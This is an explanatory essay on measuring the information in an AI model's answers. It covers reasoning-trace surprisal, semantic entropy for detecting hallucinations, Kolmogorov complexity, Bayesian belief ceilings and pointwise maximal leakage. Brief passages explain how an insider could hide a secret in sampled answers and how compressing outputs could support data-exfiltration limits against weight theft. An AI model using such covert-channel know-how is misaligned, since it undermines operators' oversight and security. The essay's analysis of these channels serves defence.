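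The trace has a surprisal too. At 0.3 bits per token, which is realistic for a reasoning model, a 1,000-token trace has a surprisal of 300 bits. The answer adds only 0.007 bits because the trace has already settled it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measures this effect by taking the answer's surprisal without reasoning and calculating the fraction that the trace removes. In the forager's case, the trace removes 99.7% of the 2.74 bits. The paper treats a disproportionately high score as a sign that the trace essentially contains the answer.

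*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports near-certainty of this kind in models that handle both images and text. On 200 maths questions with pictures, the researchers asked a model to reason and answer, then do so again with everything so far still in its context. The first answers had appreciable surprisals, but these fell towards zero after a single round. The paper treats this as overconfidence, since reasoning traces that mention an answer tend to raise the model's confidence in it even when it is wrong.

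The figure also depends on where in the trace it is measured. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the probabilities of the possible answers at each step of the reasoning. In *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), researchers cut traces on competition maths problems at intermediate points and let the model finish from each one. In some cases most of the continuations reached the correct answer, although the original trace had gone wrong near the end. The answer the user received was then uncommon for that model, even if the last few steps made it look certain. An answer can also be probable because many different traces lead to it, although each trace is improbable by itself, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out.

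For someone who sees only the answer, the appropriate probability is the average over traces. Nobody can sum over all the traces, so in practice the probability is estimated by running the model many times and counting how often the answer appears. An answer with a probability of 0.021 appears about once in 48 runs, but one with a surprisal of 20 bits appears about once in a million. The surprisal of a rare answer from a reasoning model may therefore be impractical to measure.

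### Words and meanings

Only the answer class matters to the forager, and here that class is every reply that means no. If those are exactly the replies that start with "No", the class has a surprisal of 2.74 bits, compared with 6.06 bits for the words "No, toxic".

Padding alone can account for much of the difference. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Opus to solve competition maths problems, then to rewrite its solutions as briefly as possible while keeping enough to infer the answer. The rewrites were about a quarter as long. They had more bits per character because they left out predictable wording such as "Therefore", but their total compressed size was only about half that of the originals.

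Researchers who study hallucination, in which models state falsehoods fluently, needed a measure that ignores wording. A model that gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question is probably guessing, but different wordings of one answer are not evidence of guessing. Kuhn and colleagues proposed *semantic entropy*, the entropy over classes of meaning, in 2023 to distinguish the two cases. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2024 that semantic entropy detects some hallucinations, known as confabulations, and that the method also works on unfamiliar questions.

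*HalluScan* (2026) sets out a simple version. A program samples K answers to the same question, and a second model checks them in pairs. If two answers imply each other, they go into the same class. Each class's probability is its share of the K answers, and the entropy is computed over the classes. Suppose ten sampled answers are all worded differently, but eight mean yes and two mean no. The entropy over the wordings is log2(10), or 3.32 bits, while the entropy over the meanings is 0.72 bits. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark, weights the sampled answers using the probabilities the model gave them, instead of counting each one equally.

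A plain count over ten samples gives any class that appears an estimated probability of at least 0.1, so its estimated surprisal is at most about 3.3 bits. This limit hardly matters for detecting that a model is guessing, but it rules out measuring how unusual a rare answer was.

Later methods mostly try to compare meanings more finely or with less computation. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) describes several, including kernel language entropy, which replaces separate classes with degrees of similarity. The original method, semantic entropy, is no longer strong by itself on every test. In *BEACON* (2026), it scored 0.595 at separating hallucinations from sound answers, where 0.5 is chance, and a system that combined it with 30 other signals scored 0.825. Semantic entropy also cannot detect a mistake that a model makes every time, because its value is then zero.

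Classes of meaning also don't quite match answer classes. "No, it is toxic" and "No, the law protects that species" mean different things, but either would keep the forager from eating the mushroom. "Yes" and "Yes, if you boil it twice" are close in meaning, but confusing them could put someone in hospital. A program that compares meanings doesn't account for what the forager will do with the answer.

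### Chat models have narrower distributions

The training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, called *post-training*, makes its outputs much more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with a *branching factor*,

B = 2^(H/N),

where H is the entropy of the output in bits and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about its next token as if it were picking freely among four, which is 2 bits per token.

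Yang and colleagues drew 50 outputs per prompt from models in the Llama family, before and after post-training, on tasks from exam questions to news writing. Post-training typically reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.26. Models trained to reason at length had lower branching factors than ordinary chat models, even among outputs cut to the same length.

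They also measured a publicly documented series of models at each stage of training, using a story-writing task. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after training to imitate example answers, and to 2.17 after training on people's preferences between answers. For a 500-token story, the full drop would reduce the entropy from about 1,010 bits to 560. When the researchers replaced part of the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again.

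Different companies' models may also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers were with software that represents a text's content as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In their best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

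Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When they looked only at pairs of answers with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains, but without human answers for comparison, nobody can say whether the models are unusually repetitive. They also found many metaphors besides the river and the weaver, although 80.5% of the 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models compared time to a river. In an answer picked at random from those 750, a river has a surprisal of 0.31 bits, while a glacier, which appears in 2.9% of them, has a surprisal of 5.1 bits.

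A model with low entropy can still influence people. Post-training lowers a model's entropy, since a model that reliably gives the same good advice has lower entropy than one that rambles. But companies post-train their models to make the answers more useful, which gives people more reason to act on them.

### The zero-bit objection

Greedy decoding is the extreme case, because it makes the model deterministic, so its answer has a surprisal of zero bits under the sampling distribution. Suppose the forager's mushroom is poisonous, the model answers "Yes", and the forager eats it. If a million people described the same mushroom in the same words, they would all get the same answer. A persuasive essay or a working computer virus written by the model would also have a surprisal of zero.

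One can prove an influence bound from the sampling distribution, and it remains true here. Let q be the probability of an answer, and let P(harm) be the base rate of harm when answers come from this model. The base rate is an average over all the model's answers, so it must be at least q × P(harm | answer). Therefore

P(harm | answer) ≤ P(harm) / q.

When q = 1, the model always gives this answer, so harm is exactly as likely after the answer as it is on average when people ask this model this question. If 60% of foragers who read "Yes" eat the mushroom, that average is already 60%, and the bound guarantees only that the probability won't exceed 60%. The bound limits how much more likely harm can be after one answer than on average, but it doesn't limit the average.

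High entropy is not a reliable sign of influence either. If an operator has the model end every answer with 100 random decimal digits, each answer gains about 332 bits without changing what anyone does.

An experiment by Rinberg and colleagues separates the two quantities. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempted a problem, wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its work, received the answers and tried again. The answers came either from the larger Opus, which had the correct solution, or from Haiku itself. Anyone with a copy of Haiku and its settings could in principle reproduce Haiku's answers, so those answers add no outside information. On 110 school-level maths problems that Haiku had first got wrong and a larger model had got right, Haiku corrected 23.3% with Opus's answers and 19.1% with its own. On algebra problems it did slightly better with its own answers, 28.6% against 27.5%.

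Some of these corrections were probably due to luck, since Haiku's results vary from one attempt to the next. But the transcripts suggest that checking the work accounted for much of the improvement. In 31% of the problems that Haiku corrected with Opus's help, every answer it received was "yes". If Haiku could have predicted each "yes" with a probability of 0.8, ten of them would carry only 3.2 bits in total. Even a predictable answer can change what its recipient does by prompting it to check its work again.

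### When the model's own probabilities are the right ones

The figure measures what the answer tells an observer who already knows the model, the prompt and the settings, not the answer's influence. Such an observer learns nothing from a deterministic model's answer, so the figure is zero. But that holds only for an observer who has already done the computation or could do it with no time or effort. Someone can own a deterministic program that factors 900-digit numbers and still not know the factors until it has run for a month. The zero doesn't apply to the forager, who doesn't have the model's weights or the time to do the computation.

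The figure is right for two parties who do share a model. Rinberg and colleagues point out that such parties need to send only the difference between what the model would have generated and what the sender wants to convey. If the shared model is deterministic and both parties have the prompt, the sender doesn't need to send anything, as with Shannon's machine for computing π. However, both computers must produce exactly the same probabilities, and the rounding errors that make greedy decoding unreliable can also make decompression fail.

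Compressing answers with a shared model could help protect a model's weights from theft. One proposed defence is to limit how much data can leave a data centre, since a thief can't get more than 10 gigabytes out under a 10-gigabyte limit. Legitimate answers also count towards the limit, so compressing them would let the operator tighten it without cutting off honest users.

The entropy of the sampling distribution also limits how much someone can hide in ordinary-looking answers. If an insider controls the random draws and wants to smuggle out a secret without changing how often each answer appears, they can hide, on average, no more bits in an answer than this entropy. If the model is deterministic, the insider can't hide anything, because anyone who reruns it would notice a changed word.

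An auditor can use the same probabilities to check whether an answer came from the model and settings that the operator claims. Yang and colleagues prove a language-model version of Shannon's result on long sequences, in which the surprisal per token is almost always close to the model's average entropy per step. If the entropies for a 500-token story add up to about 560 bits, a total surprisal near 560 bits is consistent with the operator's claim. A total of 1,500 bits would suggest that the operator had used another model or prompt, or that someone had edited the text.

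## Can Kolmogorov complexity give an answer a content without any distribution?

An auditor can rerun a model to see other answers it might have given, but there are no other versions of *War and Peace* to compare it with. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968) raises the same problem for biology as for the novel. If we measured an animal's hereditary information by counting every form of animal that has ever lived, we would get less than about 100 bits, which Kolmogorov thought ridiculously low. He proposed measuring the string itself instead. If that worked for an AI's answer, nobody would have to choose between the model's probabilities, the reader's and the clinicians'.

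### A million zeros

Suppose a source sends strings of a million binary digits, with every string equally likely, and the string that arrives is all zeros. Its surprisal is a million bits, the same as any other string from this source, so Shannon's scheme needs a million digits to send it. But a very short program, "print 0 a million times", can print it. *Algorithmic information theory* uses a string of n zeros to illustrate that a code can be the best possible on average and still be very wasteful for one message. The only part of the program that grows with the string is the number n, which takes about log2(n) digits, or 20 for a million. Marking where the number ends raises this to about 30.

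The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x },

where U is a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. As with Shannon's codewords, no program may be the beginning of another.

The first million digits of π also have a low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. Most strings can't be produced by a program much shorter than they are, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. A long run of coin flips therefore almost certainly has a complexity close to its length.

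### Why the computer matters for "yes"

A string with a short program in one programming language may need a longer program in another. The *invariance theorem* limits the difference. For any two universal languages, there is a constant C such that

|K1(x) − K2(x)| ≤ C for every string x.

The proof puts a Java interpreter written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program that prints x. This makes a LISP program that prints x, so the complexity in LISP is at most the complexity in Java plus the length of the interpreter. A LISP interpreter written in Java gives the same kind of bound in the other direction. The interpreters are the same for every x, so the constant C is too. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explains that this is why people usually leave the computer out of the notation. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that the constant between LISP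 and Python may be large, but treats it as irrelevant for long enough strings.

A forty-page plan is long enough that the choice of language hardly affects its complexity. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) gives constants for two very compact languages. A string's complexity in lambda calculus is at most 130 bits more than in combinatory logic, and its complexity in combinatory logic is at most 617 bits more than in lambda calculus. Forty pages hold roughly 100,000 characters, so even at one bit per character, switching between these languages changes the total by less than 1%. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of language to differ by hundreds of bits, which is too little to matter for *War and Peace*.

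The word "yes" is far too short for the theorem to limit its complexity tightly. It takes up 24 bits in the usual 8-bit code, and Tromp's lambda calculus can print any string with a program 4 bits longer than the string, so its complexity there is at most 28 bits. The theorem then guarantees only that its complexity in combinatory logic is at most 645 bits. The true figures are probably close, because both languages can print a short word with few extra bits, but the complexity can be very different on other universal computers. One such computer could print "no" whenever its program starts with a 1, and when the program starts with a thousand zeros, skip them and run the rest normally. It can still run every program, so the theorem applies to it. On this computer, the bridge engineer's "no" has a complexity of 1 bit and "yes" has a complexity of over 1,000. Swapping the two words gives another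 universal computer, with the figures reversed.

Such computers look rigged, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule to exclude them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) lists the choice of computer among the field's outstanding problems, and suggests that it is easier to defend calling an encoding of programs natural than calling a machine natural. A rule could require the computer to have a short interpreter on some reference computer, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that someone would then have to choose the reference computer.

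In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to weight computers by how often they come up when universal computers emulate one another at random, reasoning that unnatural computers are hard to emulate. He proved that no stable set of weights exists for all computers, and he suspects that every other attempt must fail too. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constants without "explicit arbitrariness". He also thought it meaningless to ask how much the string 0110 conveys about the string 1100, and an AI's answer of "C" is nearly as short, at eight binary digits.

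### What a compressor can prove

No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity of at least a million bits. The second program would contain the first one and the number one million, which might come to 10,000 bits. It would then print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The argument resembles a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2004, *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*). Berry's example was "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words", which defines that integer in ten words.

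Upper limits on K are easy to get, since any program that prints x provides one. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) describes how to lower the limit by running all possible programs in parallel and keeping the shortest that has printed x so far. But nobody can tell in general when the search has found the shortest program, because shorter ones may still be running and may never stop. A compressor such as gzip gives a limit quickly, but the total has to include the instructions for decompressing the file, as *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) explains. A language model can compress a text much further than gzip, but the model's gigabytes then count towards the limit.

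Uncomputability is not a serious problem for the claim that an answer carries at most a certain number of bits, because that claim needs only an upper bound. It is a problem for proving that an answer carries a lot of information. *Algorithmic information theory* shows that a sound formal system can prove only finitely many strings to be incompressible. A page of digits in an AI's answer could look random to every statistician and still come from a short program.

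### The universal distribution

Kolmogorov complexity and entropy nearly agree on average. If a program can compute the probabilities in a distribution P, then

0 ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) − H(P) ≤ K(P) + c,

where K(P) is the length of the shortest such program and c depends only on the computer. The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest programs form a code, and no code of this kind can have an average length below the entropy. The right-hand one holds because a program for x can consist of a description of P followed by the codeword for x in the code that suits P. A million flips of the bent coin have an entropy of about 81,000 bits. Describing the coin and the number of flips takes perhaps a few dozen bits more, so the average complexity is also about 81,000 bits.

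For a language model, K(P) can be enormous because describing the probabilities may require the model's weights, so the two measures can differ widely. A persuasive essay from a deterministic model has a surprisal of zero under the sampling distribution, but its complexity may be thousands of bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that a distribution with all its probability on one string needs a description about as long as the string's own, if not longer. The surprisal is zero given the model and the prompt, whereas K is defined given only the computer.

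Complexity also provides a distribution of its own. The *universal distribution* gives each string the weight

m(x) = 2^(−K(x)).

These weights add up to at most 1, for the same reason that codewords can't take up more than the available space. Up to a constant factor, m(x) is the probability that a computer prints x if coin flips supply its program. If a 100-bit program prints a thousand zeros, coin flips are 2^900 times as likely to produce that program as to produce the zeros directly. Vitányi uses this comparison to explain why a long run of heads makes people suspect a cause, even though a fair coin is equally likely to produce any other sequence of the same length.

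The distribution is universal in the sense that no computable distribution gives any string much more probability than m does:

P(x) ≤ 2^(K(P) + c) × m(x).

K(x) is the surprisal of x under m, so Kolmogorov's measure has an ensemble too, and the choice of computer determines it. m is therefore less neutral than it looks to someone who can't decide whose probabilities to use. The rigged computer gives "no" a weight of one half and "yes" a weight below 2^(−1,000). The inequality also guarantees only that a complex answer has a high surprisal under any simple distribution. A simple answer can have a high surprisal too, as the million zeros do under the uniform source.

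One can put m into the influence bound, which becomes

P(harm | answer) ≤ P(harm) × 2^K(answer).

The base rate of harm, P(harm), is now the probability of harm when a computer running random programs writes the answers. If "yes" has a complexity of 30 bits, its weight is about one in a billion and the factor is about a billion, so the bound helps only if the base rate is well below one in a billion. But if 60% of the foragers who read "yes" eat a poisonous mushroom, those cases alone add about 0.6 in a billion to the base rate, which makes the bound at least 60%.

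### Complex answers that do nothing

K does measure something real about an individual string. It distinguishes the million zeros from a million coin flips, which are equally probable under the uniform source, without assuming anything about where the string came from. In *Kolmogorov Complexity and Information Content*, Chedid (2017) defends K as an objective measure, arguing that the length of the shortest program that outputs a string is a property of that string, whereas entropy describes a source.

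Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how much an answer influences what its reader does. "Yes" could kill the forager, though its complexity is at most 28 bits in Tromp's lambda calculus. A thousand coin flips have a complexity of about 1,000 bits and give nobody who reads them a reason to act differently.

Critics have also objected that a 1,000-character passage from *War and Peace* has a lower Kolmogorov complexity (K) than 1,000 characters picked at random, which come to about 5,000 bits if the alphabet has 32 symbols. The physicist Peter Grassberger concluded that K measures randomness, and that "complexity" should mean something between total order and total disorder. Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist, proposed counting only the description of a string's regularities.

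Chedid replies with Kolmogorov's idea of dividing the shortest program into one part for the regularities and another for accidental detail. For a table of planetary observations, the first part would contain the law of gravity and the second the measurement errors. If only the first part counts as meaningful, Tolstoy's passage has more meaningful information than the random characters. Chedid gives the United States tax code, which is full of separate rules, as an example of a text with a great deal of meaningful information. This division keeps random padding from counting as meaningful, but it doesn't help with "yes", which has almost nothing in either part.

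K also does not depend on the question, so "no" has the same complexity whether the engineer asked about the bridge or about lunch. *Algorithmic information theory* describes a workshop where several participants insisted that a measure without "aboutness" does not measure information at all. It replies that a long random number x clearly provides nearly all the information needed to write down 3x, although neither number refers to anything in the outside world. That is a fair defence of the word "information", but the effect of a "no", such as whether it stops the construction of a bridge, still depends on what the engineer asked.

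### What the reader already knows

Kolmogorov was more interested in what one object conveys about another. The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input, and the information that y conveys about x is K(x) − K(x|y). This difference can't fall below zero by more than a constant. The probabilistic version can be negative for a single message, which Kolmogorov considered a paradox. For the screening AI's "refer", it was −0.53 bits. But his version can't determine how much information "refer" conveys, because the constant is much larger than half a bit.

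To measure what an answer adds for a particular reader, y has to represent everything that reader knows. A forty-page plan has a conditional complexity of almost zero for a reader who already has a copy, and perhaps 100,000 bits for a stranger. Kolmogorov's department at Moscow State University had people guess how literary texts continued, which gave upper estimates of the complexity given what the guesser knew about the language, style and content. These estimates ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character, with N. G. Rychkov achieving 0.9 to 1.1 and others guessing less successfully. Such estimates depend on the guesser as well as the text, so conditioning brings back the dependence on a reader that Kolmogorov's measure was supposed to remove.

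If y consists of the model, the prompt, the settings and the random seed, a short program can reproduce any answer by rerunning the model, so every answer's conditional complexity is at most a constant. The zero-bit objection then applies again, even to an essay that persuades thousands of people.

K also doesn't depend on how long a program takes to run. Suppose a bank protects its messages with a 900-digit number that is the product of two 450-digit primes, and an AI tells a thief what the primes are. Given the number, the primes have very low complexity, because a short program can find them by trying every divisor, but that program would take far longer to finish than the thief could wait. Kolmogorov called this failure to account for difficulty an important disadvantage of his definitions.

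Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention a variant by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Trying every divisor would take up to about 10^450 steps, which adds about 1,495 bits, as many as it takes to write out one of the primes. But Levin's figure is a minimum over all programs, so it reflects the best factoring method that exists, whether or not the thief or anyone else has discovered it.

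## What does an answer's improbability to its reader limit?

By Kolmogorov's measure, the two primes that the AI gives the thief carry almost no information beyond the number the thief already has, but the thief could hardly have predicted them. The *reader's predictive distribution* is the set of probabilities a particular reader gives to the possible answers before seeing one. A reader who can't factor the number has to spread probability over a vast range of candidates. An answer's surprisal under the reader's distribution limits how much the answer can raise their confidence in anything.

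### A ceiling from Bayes' rule

Suppose a reader has some hypothesis h in mind and receives the answer a. Bayes' rule gives the probability the reader should then have for h:

P(h | a) = P(h) × P(a | h) / P(a).

Here P(a | h) is the probability the reader would give to the answer if h were true, and P(a) is the probability the reader gave to it overall. Dividing by P(h) gives the factor by which the answer changes the reader's confidence:

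P(h | a) / P(h) = P(a | h) / P(a) ≤ 1 / P(a) = 2^s,

where s is the answer's surprisal for this reader. The inequality holds because P(a | h) can't be more than 1. This is an influence bound on beliefs, and it covers every hypothesis at once.

The reader in the four-treatments case gave "C" a probability of 0.05, so the answer can multiply that reader's probability for any hypothesis by at most 20. If the reader thought it 1% likely that the patient had a rare infection, "C" can raise this to at most 20%. It reaches 20% only if the reader was sure that the AI would answer "C" if the patient had the infection. If the reader expected "C" in only half of those cases, the probability rises to 10%.

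The derivation assumes nothing about the AI, which may be brilliant or dishonest. The reader can still be wrong, since someone who trusts a lying AI can go from 1% to 20% confidence in a falsehood. The table gives the highest probability a hypothesis can reach from various starting probabilities.

| Reader's probability for the answer | Surprisal (bits) | Hypothesis at 50% | At 10% | At 1% | At one in a million |
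|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.03 | 51% | 10.2% | 1.02% | 1.02 in a million |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 20% | 2% | 2 in a million |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20 in a million |
| 0.001 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

The ceiling is a weak limit for hypotheses the reader already takes seriously. The bridge engineer who thought "yes" and "no" equally likely gets 1 bit from "no", so that answer can at most double the probability of any hypothesis. If the engineer also thought the design 50% likely to be unsound and trusts the AI completely, "no" raises that probability to 100%, and a longer message could not raise it further.

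The ceiling is more useful when the reader expected the answer or thought the hypothesis very unlikely. An answer to which the reader gave probability q can't raise the probability of any hypothesis by more than 1 − q, so an answer the reader thought 98% likely adds at most two percentage points. A 10-bit answer can raise a one-in-a-million hypothesis to at most about one in 1,000.

An answer can lower a probability by any factor, even to zero. But lowering the probability of a hypothesis raises the probability of its opposite, which is also subject to the ceiling. If the reader is 99% sure that the patient doesn't have the infection, "C" can't lower that probability below 80%, but if the reader is only 95% sure, "C" can lower it to zero.

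For long answers, the exact wording is so improbable that the ceiling is useless. Even at 0.9 bits per character, the lowest of the Moscow estimates, a forty-page plan of 100,000 characters has a surprisal of 90,000 bits, and a ceiling of 2^90,000 rules nothing out. Grouping wordings into answer classes helps if the reader learns nothing more about h from the exact wording. Going from the class to the exact words then shrinks P(a | h) and P(a) by the same proportion, so the reader can use the surprisal of the class. That works for "C" and "Treatment C", but usually not for a forty-page plan, because people usually read such a plan for its details.

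Ceilings also multiply over a series of answers, because surprisals add. Ten answers of 1 bit each allow a factor of 1,024.

### Pointwise maximal leakage

The ceiling replaces P(a | h) with 1, its highest possible value. Privacy researchers use a tighter figure that keeps the actual value of P(a | h). They usually study a hidden input, such as a password, and an observable output that depends on it, such as the delays between keystrokes. In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) asked how much a single output y reveals about the hidden input X to an adversary who knows all the probabilities and has unlimited computing power.

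They start from guessing. The adversary wants to guess some quantity U that depends on X, possibly with some randomness added. The leakage for this U is the logarithm of a ratio: the chance of guessing U correctly after seeing y, divided by the chance before. Since nobody knows what a given adversary is after, the definition takes whichever U makes the ratio largest. Saeidian and colleagues prove that the result has a simple form:

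ℓ(X → y) = log2 max P(x | y) / P(x),

where the maximum is over all values x that had a positive probability. (They use natural logarithms, and base 2 gives bits.) This is the Bayes factor for the hidden value that gains the most. *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information* (2025) calls it a "pointwise amplification of belief". By Bayes' rule the ratio equals P(y | x) / P(y), so the leakage can't exceed the output's surprisal.

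In the screening example, 10% of patients are ill, and the answer "refer" raises the probability of illness to 50%. The leakage is log2(5), or 2.32 bits, which is less than the answer's surprisal of 2.64 bits. The leakage counts only this rise in the probability of illness, while the surprise measure averages it with the fall in the probability of health.

The answer "refer" makes a patient's health harder to guess. Beforehand, the guess "healthy" is right 90% of the time, and after "refer" no guess about the patient's health is right more than half the time. But "refer" can raise the chance of guessing a different target fivefold. Suppose each healthy patient gets a random number from 1 to 9 and each ill patient gets the number 10, so that every number covers 10% of the patients. Without the AI's answer, any guess at a patient's number has a 10% chance of being right. After "refer", the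 guess "10" has a 50% chance. The general proof similarly splits the likely values of X into pieces about as improbable as the least likely value.

The second definition replaces guessing with gain. The adversary picks an action and receives a gain that depends on X, for example for finding a password within three tries or for naming a place close to someone's real location. The leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing y can increase the best expected gain, over all rules for awarding gains. Saeidian and colleagues prove that this equals the leakage defined by guessing. The same number therefore limits how much an AI's answer can increase both a reader's chance of being right and the reader's expected gain from acting on the answer.

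The gains can't be negative, which excludes some ordinary decisions. For example, if a gambler's best bet breaks even on average before a tip and wins £10 on average after it, the gambler's average winnings have improved by an infinite factor.

The probability of X's rarest possible value also limits the leakage. If 10% of patients are ill, no answer can leak more than log2(10), or 3.32 bits, about whether a patient is ill. For whether a fair coin landed heads, the limit is 1 bit, however improbable the answer.

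When X determines the output completely, the leakage equals the surprisal, because some value of X produces the output with probability 1. This helps answer the zero-bit objection to greedy decoding. The model's weights and the prompt together determine the answer, and they count as a hidden input because the forager doesn't know the weights. The answer therefore leaks its full surprisal under the forager's probabilities, which is 1 bit if the forager thought "yes" and "no" equally likely. It may leak less about the mushroom. Saeidian and colleagues prove that if a fact affects an output only through the hidden input, the output can't leak more about the fact than about the input.

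### Three outputs with different leakages

An example from the same paper has three equally likely hidden values and three outputs. Suppose the hidden value is which of three faults a machine has, and the output is the color of its warning light. Fault 1 always turns the light red. Fault 2 turns it red or amber, each half the time, and fault 3 turns it amber or green, each half the time.

| Light | Probability | Fault, given the light | Surprisal (bits) | Leakage (bits) |
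|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/2 | Fault 1 (2/3) or fault 2 (1/3) | 1 | 1 |
| Amber | 1/3 | Fault 2 or fault 3 (1/2 each) | 1.58 | 0.58 |
| Green | 1/6 | Fault 3 (certain) | 2.58 | 1.58 |

A red light doubles the probability of fault 1, from 1/3 to 2/3, which corresponds to 1 bit. Amber raises the probabilities of faults 2 and 3 by a factor of 1.5, and green triples the probability of fault 3.

Only red's leakage equals its surprisal, because one of the faults always produces red. For amber and green, the surprisal is 1 bit higher than the leakage, since even the faults that cause these colours do so only half the time. That bit comes from chance in the light, much like the random digits that an operator could add to an AI's answer. An engineer should find amber more surprising than red even though amber reveals less about the fault, so surprisal is only an upper limit on what an answer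 reveals.

Saeidian and colleagues compare this with a second channel, equivalent to a light that shows the right colour for the fault two times in three and otherwise one of the other two at random. Every colour then leaks exactly 1 bit. Maximal leakage, the corresponding average for a whole channel, is 1 bit for both lights, although only the first can identify a fault with certainty. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that rare but revealing outputs can make such averages badly understate the risk.

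### The dispute over single outputs

Several researchers doubted that leakage made sense for a single output. In *Dynamic Leakage*, Bielova (2016) tested the available measures on a program whose secret is s1 with probability 0.875, and s2 or s3 with probability 0.0625 each. The program prints "a" if the secret is s1 and "b" otherwise.

An attacker who sees "b" has learned something, because s1 is now impossible. But the entropy of the secret has risen from 0.67 bits to 1 bit, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.33 bits. Min-entropy, which depends only on the chance of guessing the secret in one try, gives a reduction of −0.81 bits, because that chance has fallen from 87.5% to 50%.

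One measure, belief tracking, did give a sensible result. It measures how much closer the attacker's probabilities have moved to the truth. If the secret is s2 or s3, its surprisal for the attacker falls from 4 bits to 1, so "b" leaks 3 bits. Bielova proved that for any deterministic program this figure equals the surprisal of the output, as pointwise maximal leakage does.

Belief tracking failed when the program involved chance. In Bielova's second example, an output raises the probability of one secret from 25% to 75% and lowers the other from 75% to 25%. Belief tracking gives +1.58 bits if the first secret is the true one and −1.58 bits if the second is, and the attacker doesn't know which applies. Both entropy measures give zero because the two probabilities have swapped. Bielova concluded that no existing measure suited such programs. Pointwise maximal leakage gives log2(3), or 1.58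 bits, whichever secret is true.

*On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) responded to Bielova by requiring that leakage never be negative. It proposed measuring leakage as the surprisal of the set of secrets that remain possible. On the warning light, this gives 0.58 bits for amber and 1.58 for green, the same as pointwise maximal leakage. For red it gives 0.58 bits, while pointwise maximal leakage gives 1, because it depends only on which faults remain possible and doesn't reflect that fault 1 is now twice as likely as fault 2.

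The researchers who defined the min-entropy version for single outputs decided not to develop it, for two reasons that Saeidian and colleagues answer. The first was that the leakage could be negative. Saeidian and colleagues reply that this happens only because the measure considers a single goal, guessing the secret itself. An observation can make that guess less likely to succeed. When every possible goal is included, the leakage is never below zero.

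The other reason was that acting on the leakage of individual outputs can itself reveal the secret. Suppose the machine's operator decides that green leaks too much and switches the light off whenever it would have been green. An engineer who knows this rule can infer from a dark light that the machine has fault 3. A filter that withholds an AI's most revealing answers has the same weakness, because a reader can draw inferences from a refusal too. Saeidian and colleagues accept that some such policies leak, but they don't think this justifies giving up on measuring the leakage of single outputs, since an operator has to measure that leakage to limit it. The operator of the light could instead show the same colour whenever it would have been amber or green. Each of the two remaining outputs would then leak 1 bit.

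### Later processing and unknown priors

High leakage means that the observer has become more confident, but they may still be wrong. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) gives the example of a database that answers whether anyone in it has a certain disease. To protect privacy, a program reports the true answer two times in three and the opposite otherwise. A second program passes on every "no" but changes half of the "yes" answers to "no".

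Suppose the true answer is no, the first program reports "yes", and the second changes that report to "no". Starting from even odds, someone who sees the first report guesses yes with 67% confidence, and someone who sees only the second guesses no with 56% confidence. The usual calculation suggests that the second program has made the secret safer, but only the person who sees the second report guesses correctly.

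Soares and colleagues therefore separate the belief that guides a guess from the baseline used to score the guess, which should be the best available knowledge of the truth. The negative leakage in Bielova's first program disappears when the attacker's old and new beliefs are scored against the same baseline. After output "b", the old belief has an expected surprisal of 4 bits about the secret and the new belief has 1 bit, a difference of 3 bits.

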